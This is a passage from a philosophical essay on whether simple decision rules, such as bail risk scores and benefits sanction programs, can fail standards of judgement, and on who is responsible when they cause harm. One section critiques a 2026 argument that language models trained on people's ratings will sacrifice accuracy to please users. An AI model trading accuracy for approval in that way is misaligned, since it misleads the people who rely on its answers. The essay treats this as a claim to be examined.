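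A randomised trial published the same year suggests the opposite. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-variable score described earlier, in randomly selected cases. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. Judges who saw the score agreed with it somewhat more often, but their decisions were no more accurate. If the court had always followed the score's recommendations, it would have demanded cash bail from more people who would not have been arrested again. The human judges were clearly preferable to the score alone if one considers needless bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio the data were inconclusive, and they did not favour the score alone at any ratio.

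Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in how the studies define an error. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the score to each judge's leniency, so they compared only how well the judges and the score ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations unadjusted, including the level of risk at which the county's scheme recommends cash bail. If that level is too low, the recommendations can be too harsh even when the score ranks people well. The two courts also used different scores. Neither study shows that a rule makes decisions worse in general, but the Wisconsin trial is a good reason not to adopt one based only on its average record elsewhere.

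Officials also have motives for following a score that have little to do with whether it is right. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%, apparently because they made leniency less risky for the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. If judges follow a score to protect themselves, their agreement with it is poor evidence that anyone has checked the case, which matters when people later try to assign blame.

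### Is the score answering the right question?

The discussion so far has treated accurate forecasting as the goal. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan dispute this in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They examined eight prominent systems, including COMPAS, that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then decide how to treat them based on those predictions. They raise seven objections, which they argue apply to all eight systems and would not be easily removed by redesign. They are criticising learned models, but several of their objections apply equally to rules that add up points.

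The outcome in the data is often a stand-in for the one that matters. Courts care about crime, but records show arrests, which also depend on where police patrol. A score may predict arrests very well and still mislead a judge about how dangerous a defendant is.

A forecast is also not enough to decide what to do. Suppose a score correctly gives a defendant a high chance of missing a hearing. Detention would prevent that, but so might a text message or a lift to the courthouse. The score cannot be used to compare these options because it predicts only what happens if the court does nothing special. The bail research offers some support for this point. The better judges in the city in Angelova's study were much more likely to order counselling or addiction treatment, while the weaker ones relied more on money bail. The better judges may have done better partly because they considered what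 would help as well as how risky the defendant was.

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil argues in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* that algorithms answer simple questions and often leave out more important ones. She considers who should be in jail before trial a philosophical and political question.

These objections do not by themselves show that human judgement is better. A judge who considers only whether a person will be arrested is asking the same wrong question as the formula, and the evidence suggests that the judge answers it less accurately. A person, unlike a simple system, can notice that the question is wrong, but this helps only if their job leaves room to act on it. Dawes argued that critics of formulas tend to say that results would differ with another outcome or better experts, but had failed in 25 years to produce an example. This is a fair challenge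 to anyone who claims that people would predict better, but it does not address the claim that prediction was the wrong task.

### Three standards for a decision

The quarrel over whether rules or people decide better runs together three standards.

Nearly all of the research judges decisions by their *accuracy over many cases*. A simple rule can meet this standard, often better than the people it replaces. An organisation that rejects a more accurate rule out of respect for judgement accepts extra mistakes, each of which harms someone.

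A high success rate does not guarantee *correctness in this case*. A formula that was right 90% of the time was still wrong about the professor. An accurate simple rule gets most cases right, but it cannot account for a fact it never receives. Detention adds a further problem, because no one can observe what the detained person would have done if released. Detainees therefore cannot prove that the forecast about them was wrong, even though researchers can estimate the error rate for a thousand such people.

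That leaves the third standard, *having been decided for good reasons*, as the one a detained person can use. A decision meets it when it depends on the considerations that bear on the case and nothing else. A violent crime by a stranger can't affect a simple rule's decision and, if the designer chose the inputs well, neither can other irrelevant facts. We can't say the same of many of the judges in the bail study. But the rule also can't take account of a good reason that is missing from its inputs. The designer may have had excellent reasons for adopting the rule, but those are reasons for treating people in general this way. They don't answer somebody who asks why the rule should apply to them despite a relevant fact it leaves out.

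Dawes once overheard a young woman complain that it was "horribly unfair" for a psychology department to reject her on mere numbers, without an interview. "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" she asked. Dawes answered that they couldn't, and that they couldn't have learned it from an interview either. He thought three and a half years of grades were better evidence than half an hour of talk. This seems right as a reply to her, because she assumed that people who met her would have judged her more accurately, and the evidence is against that.

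The benefits claimant who missed an appointment because she was in hospital can object to the decision without claiming that officials are good judges of character. Anyone could have checked that she was in hospital, and that fact would have changed the decision by the office's own standards, but nobody was in a position to hear it. Her complaint is still valid even if the rule makes fewer mistakes than any official would.

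A defender of the rule may have a strong argument when its mistakes fall at random. The office must choose one policy for everybody, and a claimant who did not know what the year would bring would choose the policy with the fewest mistakes, so she cannot object when it makes a mistake about her. But a rule that sanctions every missed appointment makes all its mistakes about people who had a good reason. Somebody with a chronic illness knows in advance that she is likely to be one of them, so she would have no reason to agree to the rule.

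The office can keep the rule and use the "other reason" box suggested earlier for facts like the broken leg, so it doesn't have to choose between the rule and the official's general impression. Dawes's warning about exceptions applies here too. A department that admits one applicant with a low score because of a special talent is rejecting another with a higher score, who might have an equal talent that nobody looked for. If the office hears the hospital patient's reason because she was persistent enough to telephone, it should also ask the claimants who did not call whether they had a reason.

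## Can a machine fail a standard that it is unable to meet?

The claimant who lost her benefits while in hospital has a valid complaint about the decision, but it doesn't follow that the program failed. Its files showed only "missed appointment", so it could not have treated her differently from the 900 people with the same code and no excuse. We don't normally say that people have failed because they did not do the impossible. A defender of the program could put the point like this:

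1. If someone or something ought to do a thing, then it can do it.
2. The program cannot exercise judgement.
3. So it is not true that the program ought to have exercised judgement.
4. Not doing something is a failure only if one ought to have done it.
5. So it was not a failure that the program decided without judgement.

State Farm made much the same argument in defence of its "unyielding and unimaginative" computer. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise.

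### Ought implies can

The opening premise, which philosophers usually trace to Kant, is that nobody can be required to do what they are unable to do. This is appealing because a requirement is supposed to guide what people do, and a requirement to do the impossible can't guide anyone.

The answer depends largely on what "can" means. A woman with a severe phobia of water may be strong enough to wade in after a drowning child and still be unable to do it, and most of us would not say she had neglected a duty. The program's case is simpler because, with its rules and inputs held fixed, it can't spare the hospital patient in any sense of "can". The ability to write it differently belongs to its designer.

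Critics of the principle give the example of a man who gambles away the rent on Thursday and can't pay it on Friday. His landlord will say that he still ought to pay. Defenders reply that his real obligation was not to gamble the money away.

The principle that "ought" implies "can" is harder to apply to belief. We say that people ought not to hold contradictory beliefs, but nobody can believe something just by deciding to. So it seems that we must reject one of three claims: that there are things people ought to believe, that "ought" implies "can", or that we lack control over our beliefs. Some philosophers loosen "can", so that a person can revise a belief if their ordinary ability to weigh evidence would let them. Côté-Bouchard, in *"Ought" implies "can" against epistemic deontologism*, keeps the principle and rejects the idea that calling a belief justified is a claim about what someone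 ought to believe. He thinks the principle requires this even if we set aside whether belief is voluntary.

If he is right, a belief can be unjustified even though the believer has broken no duty. That would undermine the claim that not doing something is a failure only if one ought to have done it. In Britain, learner drivers must read a number plate from 20 metres away. A learner whose eyes are too weak fails the test, and it would be odd to deny this because she couldn't have passed. She has done nothing wrong, but she has fallen short of a standard, as a heart valve or a harvest can.

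So the defender's argument shows that the program had no duty to exercise judgement, but it leaves open whether the program or its decision met the right standard. The program's inability to exercise judgement also matters less than it first seems, because the claimant only needed the decision that a person with judgement would have reached, and a program with a hospital field could have given it to her.

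### Clocks that ought to chime

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described standards for things that can't follow them. His example, in *Language as thought and as communication* (1969), is that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. This is an *ought-to-be*, which describes how an object or a person should be. Its general form, set out in *Deberes de ser* (Giromini, 2023), is that X ought to be in state E whenever such-and-such is the case. An *ought-to-do* is addressed to somebody who can act on it, and has the form "in these circumstances, do this". Sellars also called the two "rules of criticism" and "rules of action", as O'Shea (2018) explains in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*.

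To obey a rule of action, a person has to know the rule, see that it applies, and be moved to act on it. A clock that chimes every quarter of an hour can conform to its rule without knowing what a chime or a quarter of an hour is. A small child learning to say "red" when shown red things is in a similar position. The parents know the rule and correct mistakes, and the child only has to say the right word.

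Sellars thought that every ought-to-be implies an ought-to-do for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* shows how with a dog:

```
dogs ought to come when their owners call
so my dog ought to come when I call
it will come only if I train it
so I ought to train it
```

The dog is never under an obligation in this reasoning. In *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), Sellars wrote that "trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's". He added that a trained response is correct or incorrect as an event can be, not as an action can be.

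Giromini distinguishes the thing that must meet the standard from whoever is responsible for making sure it does. We call a clock correct or incorrect, but we praise or blame the clockmaker. Similarly, the hospital patient can call her sanction incorrect without blaming the program, and then ask who should have prevented it.

Giromini warns against treating ought-to-be's as a second-class sort of rule for objects and infants, because another of Sellars's examples is that people ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved. Nobody can feel sympathy on command, so this is a standard for a state and not for an action. But adults can work on their own responses, so the person who should feel the sympathy also has to bring it about, while a clock or a benefits program always needs somebody else to make it meet its standard.

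Ability still matters on this account, but the relevant ability belongs to the people around the machine. According to Giromini, an ought-to-be can cover anything we have the power to affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly says that talk of such standards is empty unless there are agents who recognise them and act. "It ought not to rain on the wedding" is only a wish, but an office can act on "Hospital patients ought not to lose their benefits for missing appointments" by adding a field or telephoning people before it cuts them off.

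Giromini argues that the standard for the clock is separate from the clockmaker's duty. A clockmaker might repair a clock without good reason, and the clock would still work correctly. The spring might also snap even though a careful clockmaker did everything he should. We can therefore establish that a machine's decision was wrong before we know whether anyone was at fault, and it remains wrong even if nobody was.

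Sellars's account is less helpful on who has the duty and how much it demands. Both are obvious when there is one clock and one clockmaker. But a benefits program has legislators, a department, a contractor and clerks, and each may reasonably think the job belongs to another. No one can guarantee that a claimant with a good excuse will never lose money, so the duty that follows from the standard is presumably to take reasonable steps towards it, and people will disagree about which steps are reasonable.

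### A good knife and a defective toaster

The standards for clocks and knives come partly from how the word "good" works. Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" behaves like "small" and unlike "red". A red car is a car and is red, but a small elephant is only small for an elephant. In the same way, Geach thought, nothing is simply good. It is a good knife, or a good something else, and we have to know what knives are for before we can tell whether one is good.

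Judith Jarvis Thomson developed this idea in *Normativity* (2008). She argued that some kinds of thing come with their own standards, so knowing what a toaster is tells us what a good one would be like. Pebbles are not such a kind, so a pebble cannot be defective. We call a toaster defective if it leaves bread cold, without asking whether it could have done better.

This explains why inability is no defence for a toaster, but it doesn't give the hospital patient all she needs, because the verdict depends on what kind of thing we take the benefits program to be. The program is excellent as a device for finding files with a certain code and acting on them, but poor as a decision-maker on sanctions, because an official in that job is supposed to consider whether people had a reason. Both descriptions fit, and a vendor will naturally prefer the first while a claimant prefers the second.

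The choice isn't arbitrary, though, because the office gave the program the work of an official and so brought it under the standard for that work. It would be silly to call the program a bad chess player, since nobody has asked it to play chess. We call a machine's decision unreasonable when we would never say that of a falling rock, and the best explanation seems to me to be that we are measuring the decision against the role somebody gave the machine.

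A thing can also be good of its kind without being morally good, as a thumbscrew can. A program built to refuse as many claims as possible might be very good of its kind, but that would not make its refusals fair. Complaints that a decision was unfair depend on standards for how to treat people, which we can't get from the tool's purpose.

### Do norms apply to made things at all?

Some philosophers would say that this way of talking is loose. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, calls them normative realists and takes Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy as examples. They explain norms through reasons, meaning facts that count for or against an action. For Raz, a norm such as "obey your superior" gives a reason to obey and also rules out acting on certain competing reasons. Dancy objects that the superior might be drunk, and prefers to say that facts favour actions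 more or less strongly. Both hold that only people have reasons, so only people are subject to norms. On Dancy's view, "a knife ought to be sharp" is not a normative claim unless it favours some action, such as an engineer making sharp knives.

Vaesen thinks this fits badly with ordinary practice, because standards institutes publish norms for cars as well as for the engineers who build them. A realist could dismiss talk of norms for cars in two ways, and Vaesen gives examples against both.

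An "ought" about an object can express a standard, though the realist might say it only expresses what we expect. If I drop a pen, it ought to fall, but if it floated, I wouldn't call it a bad pen, whereas I would if it released no ink. The two can even conflict. Suppose you come back to your car and find that you left the lights on and they have nearly gone out. You don't expect the car to start, but it still ought to, in the sense that a working car would.

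Alternatively, the realist might say that "this car ought to start" is shorthand for what the manufacturer ought to have done. That may suit a new car that explodes when you turn the key, but not one that won't start because it is old. The old car is a poor means of transport, yet its maker did everything anyone could ask, since nobody has ever built a car that lasts forever.

I think the old car is a good example against reducing standards to *designers'* duties, but it leaves open another option, a version of which Maarten Franssen defended in *The Normativity of Artefacts* (2006). Roughly, Franssen holds that calling something a malfunctioning car means that it has features that give people a reason not to use it as a car. This account covers the old car, because its owner has a reason to take the bus. Franssen can therefore agree with the realists that reasons belong to people and still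 make sense of what we say about machines.

A broken toaster in a landfill is a small difficulty for Franssen, since nobody is going to use it. He could answer that anyone who wanted toast would have a reason not to use it. Simple decision systems raise a bigger difficulty, because the person with a complaint about a benefits program is usually not its user. If the office using the program wants to save money and doesn't care whom it hurts, the program may suit its purposes exactly. To say what is wrong, we have to count the claimant's interests among the office's reasons, whether or not the office cares about them. Franssen's approach allows this, but then moral reasons explain what is wrong, and the idea of a malfunction adds very little.

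In Vaesen's own proposal, which builds on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Philip Pettit, we interpret a made thing by assuming that it is meant to do a certain job well, and judge it on that assumption. If a machine is to count as an adder, it ought to produce eleven when it receives seven and four. Vaesen admits that this may not amount to norms in the full sense, but thinks the question is "of minor importance and can be postponed", because engineers need to talk this way regardless.

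The adder receives both numbers it has to add, the seven and the four, but the benefits program never receives the fact that the claimant was in hospital. We can therefore judge the program by whether it gave the right answer based on the file, or by whether it gave the right answer for the person. It met the first standard but not the second. When an organisation reports that its system "worked correctly", it generally means that the system met the first.

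### Malfunctions, bad designs and wrong jobs

These distinctions let us separate faults that people often lump together as "computer error".

| What is wrong | Everyday example | Simple system | Who has most reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| It malfunctions: it doesn't do what its designer specified | A pen that releases no ink | A scoring program that adds up the points incorrectly | Whoever maintains it |
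| The design is bad: it does what the designer specified, but that serves its purpose poorly | A car that lets its lights drain the battery | A selling program that ignores the price | The designer |
| It is a good tool in the wrong job | A bread knife used as a screwdriver | A score for missed hearings used to decide who needs addiction treatment | The deployer |
| It has aged | A car with worn-out parts | A rule that no longer fits the law or the population | The deployer, and the designer if they still support it |

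A program's parts don't wear out like a car's, but the world around the program changes. The Australian system that cancelled job seekers' payments kept running as before when the law changed. Nobody is to blame for the condition of Vaesen's old car, but the agencies should have noticed that the law had changed.

State Farm's computer did not malfunction, and its default start time was arguably sensible. The problem was the job the company gave it, which was to confirm cover in writing while staff were still asking whether there was any. A designer will often blame how a tool was used, while the deployer blames its design. Such disputes are easier to settle if the designer has said publicly what the tool is for. APPR has insisted that its score does not replace a judge's discretion, so a court that treated the score as a verdict would have trouble blaming APPR.

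### Can the machine itself act wrongly?

So far we have treated the machine as something like a clock or a toaster. Some philosophers think certain machines are more than that and are moral agents, which can themselves do right and wrong.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders made the best-known case for this in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They thought that arguments about machine minds had reached a dead end, and proposed to do without minds. Whether something is an agent depends on the level at which we describe it, meaning which of its features we choose to observe. At a given level, they count a thing as an agent if it

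- interacts with its surroundings,
- can change its own state without an immediate outside cause, and
- can change the rules by which it changes state.

An agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. To judge it, we set a threshold on something we can observe. The agent is good if everything it does stays within the threshold, and evil if anything it does goes beyond it. For instance, an office might set the threshold at zero sanctions on people in hospital. The program that sanctioned 100 of them would be well past that threshold, and we could find that out without asking what it knew or meant.

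Most simple systems don't qualify as agents by this test, because they can't change their own rules. Someone who saw only the results of the Public Safety Assessment over many years, as people revised it, might think it was adapting. But then its agency would depend on the observer not knowing how it worked.

The threshold is still useful without the claim about agency, because any auditor could use it to check results against an ought-to-be. Floridi and Sanders also proposed modifying, disconnecting or deleting a machine that crosses it. They did not think this made the machine responsible in the way a person is, and their sanctions look a lot like ordinary maintenance.

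Deborah Johnson replied in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) that action starts from an intention to act, and that computers don't have intentions of that kind. But she rejected the idea that they are neutral objects like stones. People design computers to behave in certain ways for certain purposes, and those purposes remain in the machine after the designers finish their work. She concluded that we should judge a computer morally as one part of what its designers and users do together.

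Johnson seems to me clearly right about systems with fixed rules. Somebody adopted the policy of sanctioning people who miss an appointment. The program still takes money from people at night, when nobody is in the office, but calling this the program's own misconduct would hide the fact that people chose the rule. Floridi and Sanders could answer that harm sometimes arises although no human did anything wrong, and that Johnson's account then leaves nobody to criticise. This worry about a responsibility gap concerns the people involved more than the machine.

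### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue against weapons that choose their own targets, partly because they doubt that anyone can turn moral judgement into rules. McDowell's argument supports that doubt. But they also argue that something would be missing even if a machine always made the right choice, because it would have neither right nor wrong reasons for making it. To show why reasons matter, they imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity and joins the army when his country goes to war against them for a just cause. He kills only enemy soldiers, exactly as a good soldier would, but most people still find this disturbing because he does it for the wrong reasons.

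One benefits official might let a hospital patient keep her money because he thinks illness excuses people. Another might do so because it takes less paperwork and he wants to go home. A program with a hospital field does so because the field contains a "yes". The patient may reasonably prefer the first official, since he is the most likely to do the right thing about an excuse that isn't on the form. Motives matter here because they affect reliability, which we could test.

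Purves and his colleagues must also show that the missing reasons matter even when results are guaranteed. People who are about to be killed are plausibly owed a decision by someone who takes their lives seriously, but it is less plausible that a driver is owed the same before a machine issues a parking ticket. A benefits sanction falls between these cases, and I doubt the argument alone could settle whether an office may automate it.

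The argument also doesn't show that the machine does wrong. The racist soldier acts badly because he can act on reasons and acts on vile ones. A machine that can't act on reasons can't do this. Any objection would apply to whoever sent a machine to do something that a person should have done for the right reasons.

Many people believe in moral constraints, such as a ban on killing one innocent person to save five. *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, 2017) argues that such constraints bind only agents, and that robots aren't agents. A robot that kills one person to save five therefore no more violates a constraint than a landslide would, and we can compare only how good or bad the results are. The paper concludes that robots should behave as if only results mattered, even if that is the wrong morality for people.

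On this argument alone, the benefits office could choose whichever rule did the least total harm, and a claimant could not object that the rule had treated her unjustly. But Talbot and his co-authors add that it is sometimes wrong to *build* a robot that behaves in this way, because its builders are agents and the constraints do bind them. An official who may not knowingly punish a sick woman as an example to others also may not write a rule that does it for him. So most of the constraints that the argument lifts from the machine still apply to the people who made it.

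P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), about how we respond to each other, helps to explain why anger at a machine feels both natural and pointless. Someone who treads on your hand by accident hurts you as much as someone who does it on purpose, but you resent them only if you think they meant it or didn't care. Resentment and gratitude are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show us. Strawson contrasted them with the *objective attitude*, in which we treat a person as someone to manage, cure or train. We take this attitude towards people who are seriously deranged, and sometimes towards others, for relief.

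Strawson distinguished two sorts of plea. Someone who says "She didn't know" is asking us to drop our resentment over one act while still regarding her as somebody we could resent. Someone who says "He's only a small child" is asking us not to regard him that way, at least for now. A defender who says that the computer did not know about the hospital seems to be making the first plea, which suggests that the computer might have behaved decently if somebody had told it. The second plea is nearer the truth. A simple system has neither goodwill nor indifference, whatever facts it has, so the objective attitude is the only one that fits. Although Floridi and Sanders talk of moral agents, the responses they recommend, which are modifying, disconnecting and deleting, are also objective.

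However, the patient may well have good reason for her resentment, even if the screen is the wrong target for it. An office that cuts people's incomes and gives them no way to explain may be showing the indifference that Strawson had in mind.

### Does the trouble lie in optimisation?

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) claims to prove that a large class of machines can't respond to norms. These are systems that work by maximising a score, particularly language models that developers train on people's ratings of their answers. Sarma argues that a system is an agent if and only if it has two abilities. It must be able to treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere justifies crossing them, and to stop when it is about to cross one, through an alarm that interrupts its reasoning from outside.

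According to Sarma, a maximising system can do neither. Its designers have to convert everything they care about into one number. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user is normally worth 10, the system will sacrifice accuracy as soon as it can gain 101 points by pleasing. A bigger penalty for inaccuracy only raises the gain required. The system also never really stops, since it moves on to the next-best option. Developers can add a filter that blocks certain outputs, but Sarma sees this as management from outside, which shows that the system can't govern itself.

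One weak point in the proof is the step from training to use. Developers use a score to shape a language model, but the finished model does not calculate that score when it answers a question. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced people who keep promises even when this leaves their descendants worse off. A process that maximises one thing can evidently produce something that does not maximise it, so the proof needs more than a description of how the model was trained.

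The argument doesn't carry over to fixed rules. A rule engine need not maximise anything. The loan rule from earlier refuses every applicant under 21, whatever their income, so its boundary is absolute. A designer can also easily make a rule engine stop by writing "if two readings disagree, stop and call a person", a rule that will interrupt everything else. Real autopilots can have such a rule. The one on Air France flight 447 disconnected in 2009 when its airspeed readings disagreed, whereas the autopilot in Sarma's own example flies on smoothly through contradictory instrument readings while a human pilot feels alarm.

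So a ten-line program appears to have both abilities that Sarma considers sufficient for agency. Since the program plainly isn't an agent, those abilities can't be sufficient as stated. Sarma could reply in two ways. One is to say that the alarm must be part of the system, unlike a watchdog timer, the device that restarts a computer when its software hangs. But a designer can build the alarm into the same program, and it is hard to see why its location should matter so much.

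The better reply is that a boundary like "under 21" is a rule, not a norm. Sarma describes norms, such as "do not assert without evidential warrant", as standards that apply even in situations nobody foresaw, and holds that no finite list of rules can match one. This does count against simple systems, but McDowell and Dancy made the same point about judgement. The conclusion that fixed rules can't respond to norms therefore doesn't depend on the argument about optimisation.

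A scoring tool falls in between. It puts everything on one scale, so a pending charge and an old missed hearing can produce the same total, but it doesn't act to raise or lower that total. It reports a number, and the court decides what to do with it. A designer who took Sarma's advice might add a separate alarm that sent cases with certain facts, whatever their total, to a person who could apply the judgement the tool would still lack.

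### One score, described in several ways

Suppose a man missed a hearing last year because he was in hospital, and police have now arrested him for shoplifting. The court uses the Public Safety Assessment, which makes an exception for defendants who missed a hearing because they were in jail, but not for those who were ill, so an assessor correctly records the missed hearing. The man's score for missing court rises, and the judge, who has five minutes and no other information, sets bail he can't pay.

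| Vocabulary | What it lets us say |
|---|---|
| Ought implies can | The tool had no duty to take his illness into account, because it could not have done so. |
| Function (Vaesen) | The tool worked. It gave the right total for the answers it received. |
| Goodness of a kind (Geach, Thomson) | It may be a good forecasting tool, but it is a bad judge of excuses. |
| Ought-to-be (Sellars) | Illness ought not to cost a man his liberty, so somebody ought to see that it doesn't. |
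| Reasons for users (Franssen) | The court has a reason not to rely on the score in his case. |
| Threshold (Floridi and Sanders) | If the limit is that nobody goes to jail for having been ill, the results are over it, and someone should change or withdraw the tool. |
| Moral entity (Johnson) | The tool carries its designers' decision to excuse jail and not hospital. |
| Right reasons (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser) | The tool had no reasons. The judge could have had some, but did not ask. |
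| Objective attitude (Strawson) | He has nothing to resent in the tool, though he may have in the court. |

These statements can all be true together, so the court's managers could quote the first two and his lawyer could quote most of the others without contradicting each other.

They could still disagree about whether the *score* was wrong. The tool forecasts whether people will miss court, and a man with a serious illness may well miss it again. If so, deleting his hospital stay would make the score less accurate, even though the stay is poor evidence that he deserves to be in jail. The standard the court broke is therefore about how it uses a sick man's score, and it could have met that standard by keeping the score the same and offering him a lift to the hearing.

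## When a machine without judgement does harm, is anyone responsible?

A judge can ask a sick man why he missed his hearing before jailing him because of his score, but nobody has a chance to question a hospital patient before a program cuts off her benefits overnight. It makes no sense to blame the program, and each of the people behind it may have a good excuse. If all the excuses hold, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that her loss seems to call for blame but nobody deserves any. Philosophers have mostly discussed such gaps as a problem with machines that learn, and the paper that introduced the idea seems to rule them out for simple systems.

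### Matthias and the operating manual

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the usual conditions for holding a person responsible: she knew the facts and was free to act otherwise. Together, these conditions give her what he calls control.

With an ordinary machine, control passes from the maker to the operator through the operating manual. The manual specifies what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict its behaviour and accepts responsibility for it when she switches the machine on. If the machine does something else, she has lost control through no fault of her own, and responsibility returns to the maker. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, because everybody knows what candles do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

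Sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm a machine does. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss. Society treats it as an accident and shares the cost.

He then imagines a vehicle that finds its own way and learns as it goes. Whenever it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose its route. This vehicle also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on facts it had gathered on Mars, which were not part of the original program. The argument runs as follows:

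1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge and control of its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual gives the operator that control, and the maker answers for any departure from the manual.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so no manual can say in advance what it will do.
4. So neither the maker nor the operator has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

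Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap in responsibility. He thinks giving them up is unrealistic because tasks such as controlling traffic and exploring planets are too complex for simple programs.

Nobody is to blame for either vehicle ending up in a hole, so we need to know why he calls one loss an accident and the other a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) sets out a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. There is a gap only if something that can act, but can't bear responsibility, does a thing for which a human would have been responsible. A sandstorm doesn't act, so it leaves no gap. A benefits program arguably passes the test, since an official who cut off a hospital patient's benefits without asking any questions would normally be responsible.

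Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) about weapons that choose their own targets. According to Oimann and Tollon's summary in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), such a weapon is autonomous enough to excuse its developers and commanders, but not enough to bear responsibility itself. Sparrow called for a ban on these weapons, partly to avoid this gap in responsibility.

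### Why fixed rules seem to be exempt

Matthias describes programmers gradually losing control. In traditional programming, someone writes every line, anyone competent can check it, and "errors are always errors of the programmer". In a rule-based expert system, programmers no longer decide the order in which the rules are applied. Matthias does not think this matters much, because the rules are still written in explicit symbols that people can inspect and correct.

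The trouble becomes serious with neural networks, which store what they have learned in a large table of numerical weights. People can find out what a network will do only by testing it, and they can't see what information it lacks. Simple systems differ on this last point, since anyone who reads the benefits rule can see that it doesn't mention hospitals.

Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to simple systems either. A rule engine has none of the independence that might excuse the people behind it. A landowner who sets a spring gun can't say that the gun decided to fire, and a department that switches on a fixed rule is in much the same position.

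The exemption is less secure than it looks, however, because the office may be able to predict the program perfectly and still be surprised by the harm. Staff can learn from a manual that the program will sanction every claimant whose file is coded "missed appointment", but not how many of those claimants will be in hospital, which depends on the claimants.

Another of Matthias's own examples causes difficulty. A program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist is set to miss very few cancers, so it raises more false alarms. Matthias says we can't justly blame the programmer for the false alarms if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand, because society has chosen to accept a risky technology for its benefits.

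That reasoning doesn't depend on learning. If it works, the benefits office could also excuse itself by announcing that its rule will wrongly sanction one claimant in ten, and that seems a poor excuse. A cancer test can't catch real cancers without some false alarms, and the people tested share in the benefit, whereas the hospital patient loses her income so that the office can save on telephone calls. Knowing a system's limits in advance isn't enough to excuse the people who accepted them, who still have to show that they were right to do so.

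Finally, being able to inspect a rule gives people control only if someone with the authority to change it also hears about the harm. Matthias writes as if there were one programmer and one operator, but a government department may have hundreds of people between the rule and the claimant.

### Four gaps in one benefits office

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a machine's ability to learn is only one cause of responsibility gaps. Systems with little or no ability to learn can also produce them if they rely on a complicated network of people and technology, as bureaucracies and companies do. They add that "responsibility" covers several things, each of which can be missing on its own.

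Suppose a department's policy team turns a law about missed appointments into a rule, and a contractor writes a simple program to apply it, with no ability to learn. Job centres enter the codes, the program cuts the payments, and a call centre takes the complaints.

A *culpability gap* exists when harm has occurred but nobody meets the conditions for blame. The policy team assumed that job centres would use a different code for people in hospital. The job centres assumed that somebody would check before payments stopped. The contractor built what the department ordered, and the call-centre worker heard that the claimant was in hospital but couldn't change the file. If each assumption was reasonable, there may be nobody to blame.

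*Moral accountability* means being answerable to one another in everyday dealings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of a gap is a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis because it came from an opaque learning system. The benefits rule is clear and only one line long, but the call-centre worker may never have seen it and can say only that the screen shows a missed appointment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow for this kind of cause too, as they also trace the gap to a lack of incentives to explain and of places within an institution where people can do so.

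*Public accountability* is the accountability that officials owe to a body that can question and judge them. The shift of power to programmers that Bovens and Zouridis found weakens it, because the public rarely sees programmers' work. Outsourcing makes this worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors that could not or would not explain failures in some US states' welfare systems. When agencies share data, a claimant may be unable to find out which of them entered the wrong code.

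*Active responsibility* is the duty to prevent future harm. People may fail in it because they don't know they have it, or because they lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. A manager at the contractor might believe that faster processing helps the public and that its effect on claimants is the department's responsibility. The call-centre worker might know that the sanction is wrong but have a target of six minutes per call.

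A fixed rule can leave a claimant without an explanation, a public hearing or anyone who tries to prevent the next mistake. These may not all be responsibility gaps. Da Silva would reserve the term for a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that seems appropriate in a case and the amount we can assign to anyone under our best theories. He argues that using the same name for other problems risks confusion, because solving one may not solve the others. Even if a department improved public accountability by publishing its rule in full, there might still be nobody to blame for the hospital patient's loss.

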